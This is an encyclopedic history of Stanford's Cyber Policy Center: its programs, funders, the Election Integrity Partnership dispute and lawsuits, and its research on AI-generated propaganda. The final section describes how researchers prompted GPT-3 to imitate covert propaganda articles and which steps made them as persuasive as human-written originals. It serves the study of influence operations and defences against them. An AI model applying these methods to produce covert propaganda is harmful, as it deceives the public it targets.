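# The Stanford Cyber Policy Center: its programs on platforms, elections and AI governance, 2019–2025

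## What the center was, who ran and funded it, and what replaced it

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center was a research center at Stanford University that studied how governments and companies should govern digital technology. It operated from June 2019 to September 2025 and focused mainly on social media, elections, online speech and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. It belonged to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), the largest of Stanford's policy research institutes. Stanford Law School later became a partner.

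A university policy center writes much of its research for legislators, regulators and company managers rather than other scholars, and often publishes it as a report without waiting for a journal. Its staff may also draft legislation, testify before parliaments, teach, advise officials, and arrange meetings between engineers and politicians. They cannot make anyone adopt their proposals, and people who do adopt them usually have several reasons, so the staff's influence is hard to measure.

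Three terms from the technology industry recur throughout the center's work. Content moderation is a platform's decision to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. Trust and safety is the wider job of preventing and handling abuse on online services. In *Creating an Academic Discipline in Online Trust & Safety*, the Stanford Internet Observatory traced the phrase to the Silicon Valley teams that find and stop abuse of their own companies' systems. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, for example by using accounts in the names of invented local citizens. If a trust and safety team uncovered such an operation, removing its accounts would be a moderation decision.

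### Founding, leaders and programs

The center grew out of the 2016 US presidential election and Russia's interference in it. As Stanford News reported in *Ahead of the 2020 election, Stanford experts urge a concerted, national response* (2019), it opened with an all-day event on June 6, 2019, under co-directors Nathaniel Persily, a law professor who specializes in elections, and Dan Boneh, a computer scientist who heads Stanford's applied cryptography group. Michael McFaul, US ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014 and director of FSI, the center's parent institute, often spoke for the project.

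FSI founded the center alone, though Stanford's later descriptions call it a joint initiative of FSI and the law school. Stanford Law School announced the partnership only after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. It said the pandemic had postponed some of the need to build up the center and that the school's support would now help it grow.

Kelly Born became the first executive director. She came from the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian philanthropy, where she had helped lead a program on political polarization, according to the center's *Kelly Born to Join Cyber Policy Center as Executive Director*. Her Packard Foundation biography lists a later return to Hewlett to run its Cyber Initiative. The center's *People*, a staff list from later in the Persily–Boneh years, includes no executive director; the senior administrator on it is David Havasy, associate director of operations. The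 center also hired Marietje Schaake, a departing member of the European Parliament, as its first international policy director.

In February 2023 Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication who studies deception and social media, replaced Boneh as co-director of the center, alongside Persily. Boneh became co-director of a program on "governance of the future web", meant to connect the center with the blockchain center he leads (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center*, 2023).

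The center did most of its work through its programs, four of which dated from its launch. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021) names two more, the Program on Platform Regulation and the Social Media Lab. The last program on this list came later.

- Internet Observatory, under Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook: research and teaching on the abuse of online services, above all social media, in real time.
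- Program on Democracy and the Internet, under Persily and the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Rob Reich: the effects of digital technology on democracy, and changes in policy and design that might improve them.
- Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, under Andrew Grotto, who had worked on cybersecurity in the Obama and Trump White Houses: global competition over technology, including the DigiChina project on Chinese digital policy.
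- Global Digital Policy Incubator, under Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, and the political scientist Larry Diamond: norms and laws to protect human rights online.
- Program on Platform Regulation, under Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer: the law of internet platforms and its consequences for users' rights.
- Social Media Lab, under Hancock: the psychology of social media, with behavioral experiments and computer analysis of language.
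- Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies: the effects of new technologies on democratic government, the rule of law and inequality, in the description on the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's archived home page.

### Early work on elections

The center released its first report, *Securing American Elections* (McFaul, 2019), at the launch. McFaul brought together its 14 authors, including himself. The opening chapter covers Russia's aims and actions in 2016, and the other seven together make about 45 recommendations.

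McFaul's top recommendation was a paper trail for every ballot, so that officials could still count the votes if someone hacked a voting machine. He and his coauthors also wanted independent experts to inspect the code of election systems and attack them as real hackers would. They argued that Congress should explicitly prohibit foreign governments and individuals from buying online ads aimed at American voters, and that campaigns should not be able to hire foreign consultants. They wanted platforms to label material from government-aligned media and restrict the targeting of political ads. For foreign policy, they proposed a designated US representative on election interference and a credible public commitment to respond to it, because in their view the United States had never had a coherent strategy of deterrence.

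Persily and Stamos took the 108-page report to Washington within days of the launch, a trip the Stanford Cyber Policy Center described in *Talking Election Security in the Nation's Capital*. Much of what the report recommended required action by Congress, the states or the White House. McFaul stressed from the start that platforms could introduce the labels and the limits on targeting on their own.

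A second project had already begun in 2018, when Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, formed a commission on elections and digital technology. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age* names four participants from FSI: Persily; Stamos; Toomas Hendrik Ilves, the former Estonian president; and Stephen Stedman, the commission's secretary general, who oversaw the research and writing. The work ran through the Project on Democracy and the Internet, which later became a center program.

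The commission's final report, from early 2020, was skeptical about how far social media was to blame for democracy's problems. In an interview for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, Stedman said that polarization and distrust had begun to rise before the internet existed, and that some popular claims had little evidence behind them. He saw a narrower danger. Democracy depends on losers accepting defeat because they expect to compete again, and on winners not using power to shut them out. Stedman called this "mutual security". Where citizens are already hostile to one another, trust is low and the media are fiercely partisan, disinformation can persuade each side that the other has stopped following these rules, even if it never changes a vote count. Losing then looks permanent, and cheating or violence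 becomes more tempting.

The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Safeguarding the legitimacy of elections* summarized the commission's proposals, which included an international convention to separate legitimate election assistance from interference, and laws compelling platforms to give independent researchers their data. To illustrate the need for such laws, Stedman cited the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers, which nobody outside the company could confirm or refute. Voluntary sharing had disappointed him because Persily had been working with Facebook on a scheme to give researchers privacy-protected data, and it moved so slowly that they lost patience.

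The commission's position on political advertising was weaker. It wanted governments rather than platforms to define what counts as a political ad. But Stedman also wanted Facebook to make advertisers sign a pledge of ethical conduct and to refuse ads that grossly distort the facts, which would leave a private company judging the truth of campaign speech. Facebook had just largely exempted politicians' ads from its standards.

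The third project, the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project, was much more practical. Persily and Charles Stewart, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set it up to help officials run a safe vote during the pandemic. In the 2020 primaries, Milwaukee closed 97 percent of its polling places, largely because it was short of poll workers, who tend to be older people, the group most at risk. Persily and Stewart (2021), in *Healthy Elections Project Releases 2020 Research Compendium*, counted more than 150 participating students and nearly 100 memos on subjects such as mail voting, drop boxes and recounts. The project tracked hundreds of election lawsuits in a public database that national news organizations used. It also persuaded Facebook to add a recruitment page for poll workers, through which more than 100,000 people signed up. Power the Polls, one of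 the project's partners, enlisted 700,000 volunteers in a larger drive, but it is impossible to say how many of them the project helped recruit.

The result was the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Virus and the Vote*, an 800-page compendium. In it, Persily and Stewart concluded that the administration of the election had succeeded by almost any objective measure, with record turnout, and that courts had rejected virtually all of the roughly seventy challenges that followed, yet many Republicans still believed the election was stolen. The center's other large project that year, the Internet Observatory's tracking of election rumors, dealt with this gap between how well the election was run and how much people trusted it.

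### Who paid

Before the center existed, the Hewlett Foundation gave $15 million to the Stanford Cyber Initiative, a university-wide research effort, The Stanford Daily reported at the time. According to Hewlett's records, its earlier funding helped create that initiative "and later the Cyber Policy Center".

Two large gifts followed within a week in July 2019. Craig Newmark, the founder of the advertising site craigslist, gave the Observatory $5 million to recruit nearly a dozen people, as Craig Newmark Philanthropies announced in *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019). The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, gave $2 million to the Project on Democracy and the Internet as part of the spending described in *Knight invests $50 million to develop new field of research* (2019). It made a separate grant of $150,000 to Keller, Fukuyama and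 the law professor David Freeman Engstrom for work on content moderation and competition policy.

Keller's program had an unusual mix of backers. *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible* (2020) announced a grant of unstated size from the libertarian-leaning Charles Koch Foundation, and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Announcing the New Program on Platform Regulation* also lists Knight, Hewlett and Microsoft. Microsoft's support is notable because the program studied laws that would bind large technology companies. The center also had public funding. The National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team led by the University of Washington, with Hancock and the Observatory's Renée DiResta as the Stanford partners, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The National Science Foundation Awards 3M to Collaborative UW and Stanford Team*. The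 center's 2021 list of 14 supporters also includes the Department of Defense.

Grants to the center itself were small by comparison. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Stanford University* (2020) lists $53,000 for a new website and a series of policy briefings. In 2022 the foundation gave $100,000 to the center and $350,000 to the Observatory, each for twelve months. The millions of dollars in documented grants therefore went to particular programs, each of which depended on its own donors. The center had little general money to support a program whose grants ran out.

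In 2024, after lawsuits and congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees, the Stanford Internet Observatory was struggling to raise new funds, according to a Washington Post report cited in OPB's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024). Stanford denied that outside pressure had made it close the program, but the Freeman Spogli Institute acknowledged in *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)* that the founding grants "will soon be exhausted". The effects of political pressure and expiring grants are hard to separate, because the program had to replace its five-year-old start-up funding just when supporting it had become controversial.

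### The journal and the conference

The Observatory's Journal of Online Trust and Safety survived. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* that a separate grant funded the journal. The grant came from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that promised two years of support (Omidyar Network, 2022) and still backs the journal.

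According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Announcing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Hancock, Stamos and the researcher Shelby Grossman started the journal in 2021 because much of the newest work on online harm had no suitable place to appear. It covers child exploitation, self-harm, terrorism, harassment, fraud and misinformation. Neither authors nor readers pay. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. According to the journal's *About the Journal*, a first decision typically takes 36 days, and publication comes about five months after submission. The editors also invite papers from the platforms' own safety teams, whose studies rarely become public.

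The Trust and Safety Research Conference has brought the same mix of people to Stanford every year since 2022. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *The Trust and Safety Research Conference* lists the fifth conference for October 1–2, 2026. The organizers expected more than 500 participants, according to the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Trust and Safety Research Conference 2026* (2026).

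### September 2025

The journal and the conference now belong to the Tech Impact and Policy Center, which replaced the Cyber Policy Center at FSI in September 2025 with Hancock as founding director. Its four programs cover digital and AI literacy, young people and their phones, AI's implications for social science, and the redesign of social media.

The mission statements suggest a change of subject more than the "broader scope" mentioned in Stanford's archive notice. The old center, as described in Stanford Law School's *Cyber Policy Center*, dealt with technologies "impacting democracy, security, and geopolitics globally" and addressed governments, international institutions and industry. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center wants its research to promote "human agency and well-being" at a time of social media and AI, and to make a difference in everyday lives. The focus has moved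 from institutions to individual users, which is Hancock's own field. This shift had begun before the name changed, as his Social Media Lab was already lead academic partner to Australia's online safety regulator on that country's minimum age for social media. Democracy and security still feature in the new center's seminar series, but none of its four programs has either word in its title.

Much of the legal work moved to Stanford Law School. Persily now co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative and the Stanford AI Governance Lab and remains a fellow at FSI, according to the law school's page *Nathaniel Persily*. Keller is director of platform regulation at the law school's Program in Law, Science & Technology, according to the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's page *Daphne Keller*. Hancock still runs the Social Media Lab.

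Less evidence remains of the other programs. The archived website's menu still lists Democracy and the Internet, Governance of Emerging Technologies, and the Polarization and Social Change Lab. It omits the Internet Observatory, the Global Digital Policy Incubator and the geopolitics program, though the home page still describes the Incubator.

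## The Internet Observatory's monitoring of platforms and the dispute over it

The Internet Observatory brought the center most of its publicity and its worst legal trouble. Alex Stamos founded it in June 2019, and much of its early work exposed government influence operations.

An investigation of this kind often began when a platform gave the researchers data on accounts it had already removed. In other cases, the researchers found a suspicious network themselves. They looked for signs that the same people ran accounts that claimed to be unrelated. If a dozen supposed strangers always post exactly on the minute, they are probably using the same scheduling software. Websites that share a server or registration record suggest a common owner. Copied sentences and computer-generated profile photos can also be signs of a network.

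Identifying who was responsible was harder because platforms can see login addresses and phone numbers that outsiders usually cannot. The researchers therefore stated how confident they were and often relied on the company to identify the country of origin. They published their findings with examples that others could examine.

*Unheard Voice*, which the Observatory published in August 2022 with the network-analysis company Graphika, applied this method to an unusual target, two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia and criticized Russia, China and Iran. Twitter and Meta had already removed them. Twitter's data covered 146 accounts and 299,566 tweets, and Meta's covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Many of the accounts posed as local people or independent news outlets. One spread a story that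 the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States. *Unheard Voice* named no agency, but Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military.

Hardly anyone responded to the accounts. The average tweet drew 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. These numbers give little support to the idea that fake accounts easily sway foreign publics, though likes are a crude measure of influence and platforms may catch the clumsiest operations first. The study also exposed an American operation, which is evidence against the later charge that the Observatory was an arm of the US government.

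### Election rumors in 2020

*Unheard Voice* covered accounts that the companies had already removed, but in the Observatory's 2020 election work, the researchers contacted the companies about posts that were still online and that the platforms had not yet decided how to handle. Most of the people spreading the rumors were real Americans, many of them prominent. Much of the later dispute concerns the researchers' contacts with the companies.

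On July 26, 2020, a hundred days before the U.S. election, the Observatory formed the Election Integrity Partnership with Graphika, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The idea came from four students whom the Observatory had funded as volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, according to the Partnership's report, *The Long Fuse* (2021). No federal agency had an explicit mandate to monitor and correct election falsehoods, least of all those that started inside the country, so local officials had nowhere to send them for assessment. About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in shifts that covered up to 20 hours a day around the election.

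Analysts looked for four kinds of content: false voting instructions, attempts to deter people from voting, encouragement of fraud, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. They did not cover attacks on a candidate's character or record. They opened a ticket, or case file, for each rumor, which could concern one post or hundreds of links.

One ticket began on October 13, 2020, when a civil society group sent in a Facebook post. Its well-meant advice about marks on ballots was wrong in some states, where officials use such a mark to show that a ballot needs follow-up. A junior analyst archived the post, answered a standard set of questions and found that people were copying the text word for word, including on other platforms. A senior analyst then added Facebook and Twitter to the ticket so that each could check the post against its own rules. A manager brought in the Center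 for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passed information between the partnership and election officials. The junior analysts watched the ticket until both platforms had replied, then closed it. Companies had to reply before a ticket could be closed, but they did not have to take anything down.

The Election Integrity Partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope between September 3 and November 19. Of these, 72 percent concerned attempts to delegitimize the results, and fewer than 1 percent involved foreign interference. Typically, someone posted about a real incident, such as discarded mail, and influential accounts then presented it as part of a plot. In the "Sharpiegate" rumor, people claimed that poll workers were handing out felt-tip pens to spoil conservatives' ballots, which drew hundreds of protesters to an election office in Arizona. The partnership found that the main repeat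 spreaders were verified accounts of partisan media outlets, influencers and politicians, including President Trump and his family.

The 72 percent is a share of the partnership's tickets, which are not a representative sample of election rumors. Analysts gave priority to swing states and could search Twitter and Facebook much more easily than Parler, a lightly moderated rival.

Of the 639 tickets, 363 tagged an outside organization, in some cases only to keep it informed. The four main platform companies replied to between 76 percent (Facebook) and 90 percent (TikTok) of the tickets that tagged them. To see what they had done, the researchers ran a program on December 7 that visited the links in the tickets:

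| What had happened to the links reported to platforms | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had added a label | 21% |
| The post was gone | 13% |
| The post was behind a warning | 1% |
| No visible action | 65% |

The program could not identify whether a platform had removed a post or the user had deleted it, so the 13 percent figure may overstate removals. It also could not detect whether a platform had shown a post to fewer people, so some of the 65 percent may have lost part of their audience.

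### How 22 million tweets became a censorship statistic

The best-known number in the dispute, about 22 million tweets, comes from a count the researchers made after the election. They used keywords and links to count tweets about the most viral rumors. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media* reports that the partnership had identified 2,890 individual tweets as possible violations of Twitter's rules. That is about one for every 7,600 tweets in the later count.

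In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, blamed the confusion on Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official. She wrote that Benz had presented the count as 22 million tweets that the partnership got censored. The journalist Matt Taibbi and others repeated the claim, and Elon Musk amplified it. DiResta was a defendant in the resulting lawsuit, so her account is partisan, but the published figures support her on this point.

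### The Virality Project

From February to August 2021, the Observatory and several partners ran the Virality Project, which used the same ticket system for rumors about COVID-19 vaccines. It covered four subjects: the vaccines' safety, their effectiveness and necessity, their development and distribution, and conspiracy theories about them. Analysts followed public posts, took tips and published weekly briefings, mainly so that health officials and doctors would know what people were hearing and could answer it. They opened 911 tickets and referred 174 of them to platforms. The project's final report, *Memes, Magnets and Microchips*, was published in 2022.

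Vaccine rumors were harder to judge than voting rumors. An election office can say at once whether a polling place is open, but in early 2021 scientists were still learning about rare side effects. The Stanford Internet Observatory acknowledged that its vaccine project had followed some rumors that nobody could yet confirm or refute.

### The critics' case and the researchers' replies

The First Amendment restrains the government and generally leaves private groups free to ask a platform to remove a post. The critics' best argument was that the Observatory had not acted as a private group, because federal officials who could not lawfully suppress citizens' opinions had helped set up a university project to press the platforms for them. The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford's records and made this case in November 2023 in *The Weaponization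 of "Disinformation" Pseudo-Experts and Bureaucrats*. The plaintiffs in *Hines v. Stamos*, a lawsuit filed that May, went further and described the work in their complaint as "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history."

The committee had good evidence of contact with federal agencies. It published a 2020 email in which an Atlantic Council employee wrote that the partnership had come about "at the request of DHS/CISA", meaning the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. *The Long Fuse* credits the students with the idea, but its timeline includes a July 9 meeting to present the concept to CISA. The Center for Internet Security filed 16 percent of the tickets, mostly passing on reports from state and local officials. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, also filed some.

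The Observatory's staff replied that CISA had never asked them to get posts removed and that they had only analyzed the officials' reports. They also said that the 2020 work had received no government money and that their only federal grant, from the National Science Foundation, came afterward. The Observatory's contact with officials was close enough to make questions about the government's role reasonable. But election officials could already report posts to platforms through the Center for Internet Security and did not need to use Stanford to hide their involvement.

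The Observatory wrongly denied the second charge, that the partnership told platforms what to remove. Its staff wrote that they "did not make recommendations to the platforms about what actions they should take." The House committee quoted tickets containing such recommendations, including "we recommend it be removed from your platforms." A federal appeals court later found that participants "sometimes recommended actions," in a ruling that Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) quotes at length.

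The staff's stronger defense was that the platforms acted independently, since they took no visible action on most of the links. In one case, DiResta wrote, Facebook had labeled a post hours before the partnership flagged it. She also claimed that the material that came down was almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The partnership's own data show that a wider range of material disappeared, including about half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots.

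The committee also accused the partnership of political bias. The politicians and commentators in the tickets were mostly conservatives, and some of the posts were jokes or opinions. The Observatory's staff answered that accounts supporting Trump's claims had spread more falsehoods about the election, and that they had flagged left-leaning accounts too. DiResta said they had invited tips from both national parties. The imbalance proves little by itself, because the losing side had more reason to dispute the result, but flagging jokes and opinions is harder to defend in a project about false claims.

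Critics' most damaging charge was that researchers had invited Twitter to police patients' accurate stories about vaccines. Taibbi published an email to Twitter in which the Virality Project offered to report several categories of posts, one of which was true content that might promote vaccine hesitancy, including "stories of true vaccine side effects."

The Stanford Internet Observatory replied that the project had never asked a platform to remove posts about side effects, but had listed the kinds of claims in circulation, asked the companies which ones interested them, and left all decisions to them. DiResta accused Taibbi of cutting emails in half to mislead readers. The Observatory's reply is only partly convincing. Health officials needed to hear about side effects that worried people, real or not, so they could respond. It is much less clear why a company that removed vaccine misinformation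 needed researchers to send it true stories, and the Observatory should have expected critics to read the offer as an invitation to suppress them.

### The courts

US courts decide a dispute only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. Both main lawsuits failed because the plaintiffs did not show that their injuries were traceable to the defendants.

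In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users sued federal officials over pressure on platforms. Stanford was not a defendant, but the Observatory figured prominently in the case. On July 4, 2023, federal district judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana issued a broad injunction that, among other things, barred officials from working with the Observatory to get protected speech removed. According to DiResta, his opinion attributed a statement to her four times that she had never made. The Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out most of the injunction but agreed that some federal officials had probably violated the First Amendment.

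The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts. She also called some of the lower court's findings clearly erroneous. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that at least one plaintiff, Jill Hines, had standing and would probably have won.

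The case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. It binds three federal agencies and imposes nothing on Stanford. The parties agreed on its terms without a trial to establish who was right.

Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 restrictions, was also the lead plaintiff in *Hines v. Stamos*, together with Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. America First Legal, founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed the suit for them in May 2023. The defendants were Stanford, Stamos, DiResta, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's lab. The plaintiffs sought damages for a class of "millions."

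In December 2024 Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to collect evidence on whether his court had jurisdiction. America First Legal declared victory and predicted that the documents would prove censorship. In the documents, Hines's content appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope because it had nothing to do with the election.

Hines's lawyers relied on timing. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one by Hines. The next day Facebook removed an article she had posted, titled *Masks Don't Work*, and limited the reach of her page. But the committee had sent a different post, which Facebook left alone, and the lawyers found no message about Hines between the partnership and Facebook.

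Hoft had a closer connection to the research, since nineteen tickets included Gateway Pundit material and the partnership had sent some of them to platforms. But Twitter suspended his account only in February 2021, months after the monitoring had ended, and no document tied the suspension to the researchers.

Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. He wrote that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar," as quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026). Only Hines appealed, as DiResta recounts in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). On November 24 three Fifth Circuit judges, all Republican appointees, affirmed the dismissal. Hines's lawyers suggested that Slack or Zoom messages might still hold evidence, but the judges answered that the lawyers had never pressed for those messages in the lower court.

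The dismissal was for lack of standing and without prejudice, so it does not by itself prevent a new suit. No court ruled on whether a university group can become an agent of the government by flagging posts alongside officials. These judgments also did not settle whether the First Amendment protects researchers who send such reports, as Techdirt argued it plainly does. DiResta wrote that the censorship theory "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence." Her claim overlooks two courts that accepted important parts of the case against federal officials in 2023, before the Supreme Court reversed them. It is much stronger for the accusations against Stanford, because three years of litigation produced no evidence that the researchers had caused either plaintiff's losses.

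The accusations had political effects long before the suit failed. DiResta argues that they served as a pretext for closing the Global Engagement Center, disbanding an FBI task force on foreign influence and cutting CISA's election-security work. The Trump administration had other reasons for wanting a smaller government, so the dispute was probably one of several causes.

### The wind-down

The Observatory had shrunk well before a court vindicated it. Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract expire, and Platformer reported that the university had told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere. The Election Integrity Partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 or later elections. Work on child safety continued under Jeff Hancock.

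DiResta rejects Stanford's denial that outside pressure closed the program. She wrote that she lost her job because of the attacks, and that lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure together led Stanford to shut down the Observatory. She is grateful that the university spent millions on the legal defense, but complains that it would not defend the research in public.

That complaint follows from DiResta's book *Invisible Rulers* (2024), which argues that influencers, recommendation algorithms and eager online crowds can together turn a rumor into something a whole community treats as fact. Institutions that stay silent, or answer late with a careful statement, let their accusers tell the story. The Observatory faced this difficulty with its own fact sheet. It worried that rebutting false claims would spread them further, and the sheet's flat denial about recommendations gave critics something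 to disprove.

The expiring grants would have hurt the program even without a lawsuit. But Stanford gave up the disputed election work and kept the less controversial research on children, which suggests that politics also influenced the cuts. Starbird was a defendant in the same lawsuit, yet her center at the University of Washington kept studying election rumors in 2024, so pressure alone did not make Stanford's choice inevitable.

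## Research on AI-generated propaganda, spam and child abuse imagery

The Internet Observatory's researchers began studying generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other media on request, well before most people had used it. In October 2021, they joined OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in gathering 30 specialists for a workshop on how propagandists might use language models, which generate text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) presented the resulting forecast in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's public release.

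### A forecast of automated propaganda

The forecast covered the actors who run influence operations, their behavior and their content. Cheap text would let more actors run campaigns and would help firms that sell propaganda as a service. Actors could expand their campaigns without more writers and use chatbots to argue with targets one at a time. Content would improve most where propagandists did not know their audience's language or culture. It would also be harder to trace, because a model can word the same message differently every time, leaving no copied sentences for investigators to find.

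A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. Goldstein and colleagues treated each of these as a stage where defenders could intervene.

At the design stage, developers could train models to be more factual. But good propaganda usually starts from something true, so a more truthful model might write more persuasive propaganda. At the access stage, companies could vet their customers and limit how much text each could generate. But every company has a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals, and the limits achieve little once an equally good model is free to download. At the distribution stage, platforms could make users prove that they are human before posting. That would threaten anonymous speech, and a propagandist could cheaply hire people to pass the test, which might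 make the fake account look more credible. For the last stage, belief, the authors considered media literacy campaigns, which may also teach people to distrust accurate reporting.

The authors endorsed none of these measures and expected defenders to need several at once. Their access stage has held up least well, since anyone can now download models far stronger than those of 2023. Distribution is probably the best place to intervene, because a propagandist still needs accounts or websites, and investigators can look for signs of common ownership whether a person or a model wrote the text.

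According to CyberScoop, nobody had yet seen a language model used in an influence campaign when the forecast came out. Researchers at Clemson University later found a case in DC Weekly, a state-backed site that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (2025) compares the site's output before and after it adopted AI tools. The site published more articles afterward, on a wider range of subjects, and the newer articles were about as persuasive as the old ones in a survey experiment. This supports the prediction about scale more than the idea that AI would make each piece of propaganda more effective.

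### Testing whether GPT-3 could persuade

The Observatory had already tested the persuasiveness of AI-generated propaganda in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults, using quotas to match the population by region and demographic group. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, including Stamos, 2024) compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3 davinci, an OpenAI model from 2020.

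The researchers chose six articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns probably aligned with Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each article, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of the style. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all.

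Each respondent first rated the main claims of four articles, without reading anything about them, as a baseline. The respondent then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, either an original or a GPT-3 version, and rated the main claims of those articles.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
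| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

A person fluent in English could close the small gap between GPT-3 and the human propagandists with little work, either by discarding two articles that did not make the intended claim or by stating the claim clearly and correcting the English in the sample articles. After either step, the remaining difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

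The 52.7 percent figure warrants more caution because the researchers picked the "best" article on each topic after seeing which one had persuaded the most respondents, so the figure partly reflects luck. They also had no alternative versions of the originals to choose from. A propagandist would have to test articles on readers before selecting them this way.

The design might also have favored GPT-3, because the researchers decided what each article's main point was and gave it to the model. As a check, they asked respondents whether the articles were trustworthy and well written. Respondents rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals, though only 38.7 percent found the originals trustworthy.

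These results don't show how propaganda affects people in daily life. The respondents had passed attention checks, were shown an article and gave their opinion right afterward. Most had probably never thought about Saudi money for a border wall, so one article could change their views substantially. Online they might have scrolled past it, seen a rebuttal or forgotten it by the next day. The covert American accounts in *Unheard Voice* drew almost no response, so finding readers can be harder than persuading them. But Goldstein and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low, since a real campaign can show people many articles and later models write better.

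Later experiments support their view of the models. Robb Willer, a sociologist who leads a program at the successor center, and his coauthors tested AI-written arguments on familiar, divisive policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), they found that the arguments changed readers' attitudes about as much as arguments written by ordinary people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models hold conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger or tailoring messages to the individual, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The GPT-3 result is best read as an early measurement of a weak model. These experiments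 used recruited participants, so they don't show how many people a propagandist could get to read AI-written messages or talk to a chatbot.

### Fake salespeople and crab Jesus

Observatory researchers found that, in practice, people used AI images mainly to make money. In December 2021, for example, one of the researchers received a sales pitch on LinkedIn from a "Keenan Ramsey", whose profile photo had only one earring and hair that faded into the background. In *This salesperson does not exist*, Goldstein and DiResta (2022) followed LinkedIn's suggestions of similar profiles and documented 1,003 fake accounts with computer-generated faces. Together, the accounts listed at least 63 current employers.

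The faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. These networks place the eyes in the same position in every unedited portrait, so the researchers could recognize many of them by sight. They sent 975 of the pictures to Sensity, a company whose detection software rated 968 as more than 90 percent likely to be artificial, though the researchers could not audit that software. They had also searched by eye and stopped once they had enough examples, so they could not use the 1,003 accounts to estimate how common the practice was.

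Companies used the fake LinkedIn accounts to find customers. A fake employee would send the first message, and a real employee would take over if the person replied. This let a company get around LinkedIn's message limits without hiring more staff. NPR (2022) found more than 70 businesses listed on such profiles. Several said they had hired outside marketers but had never authorized the use of AI-generated faces. LinkedIn removed nearly all of the accounts.

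*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) reports 7,723 such faces among almost 15 million Twitter profile pictures, or about one in 1,900. The accounts using them had fewer followers than others, though some posted a great deal.

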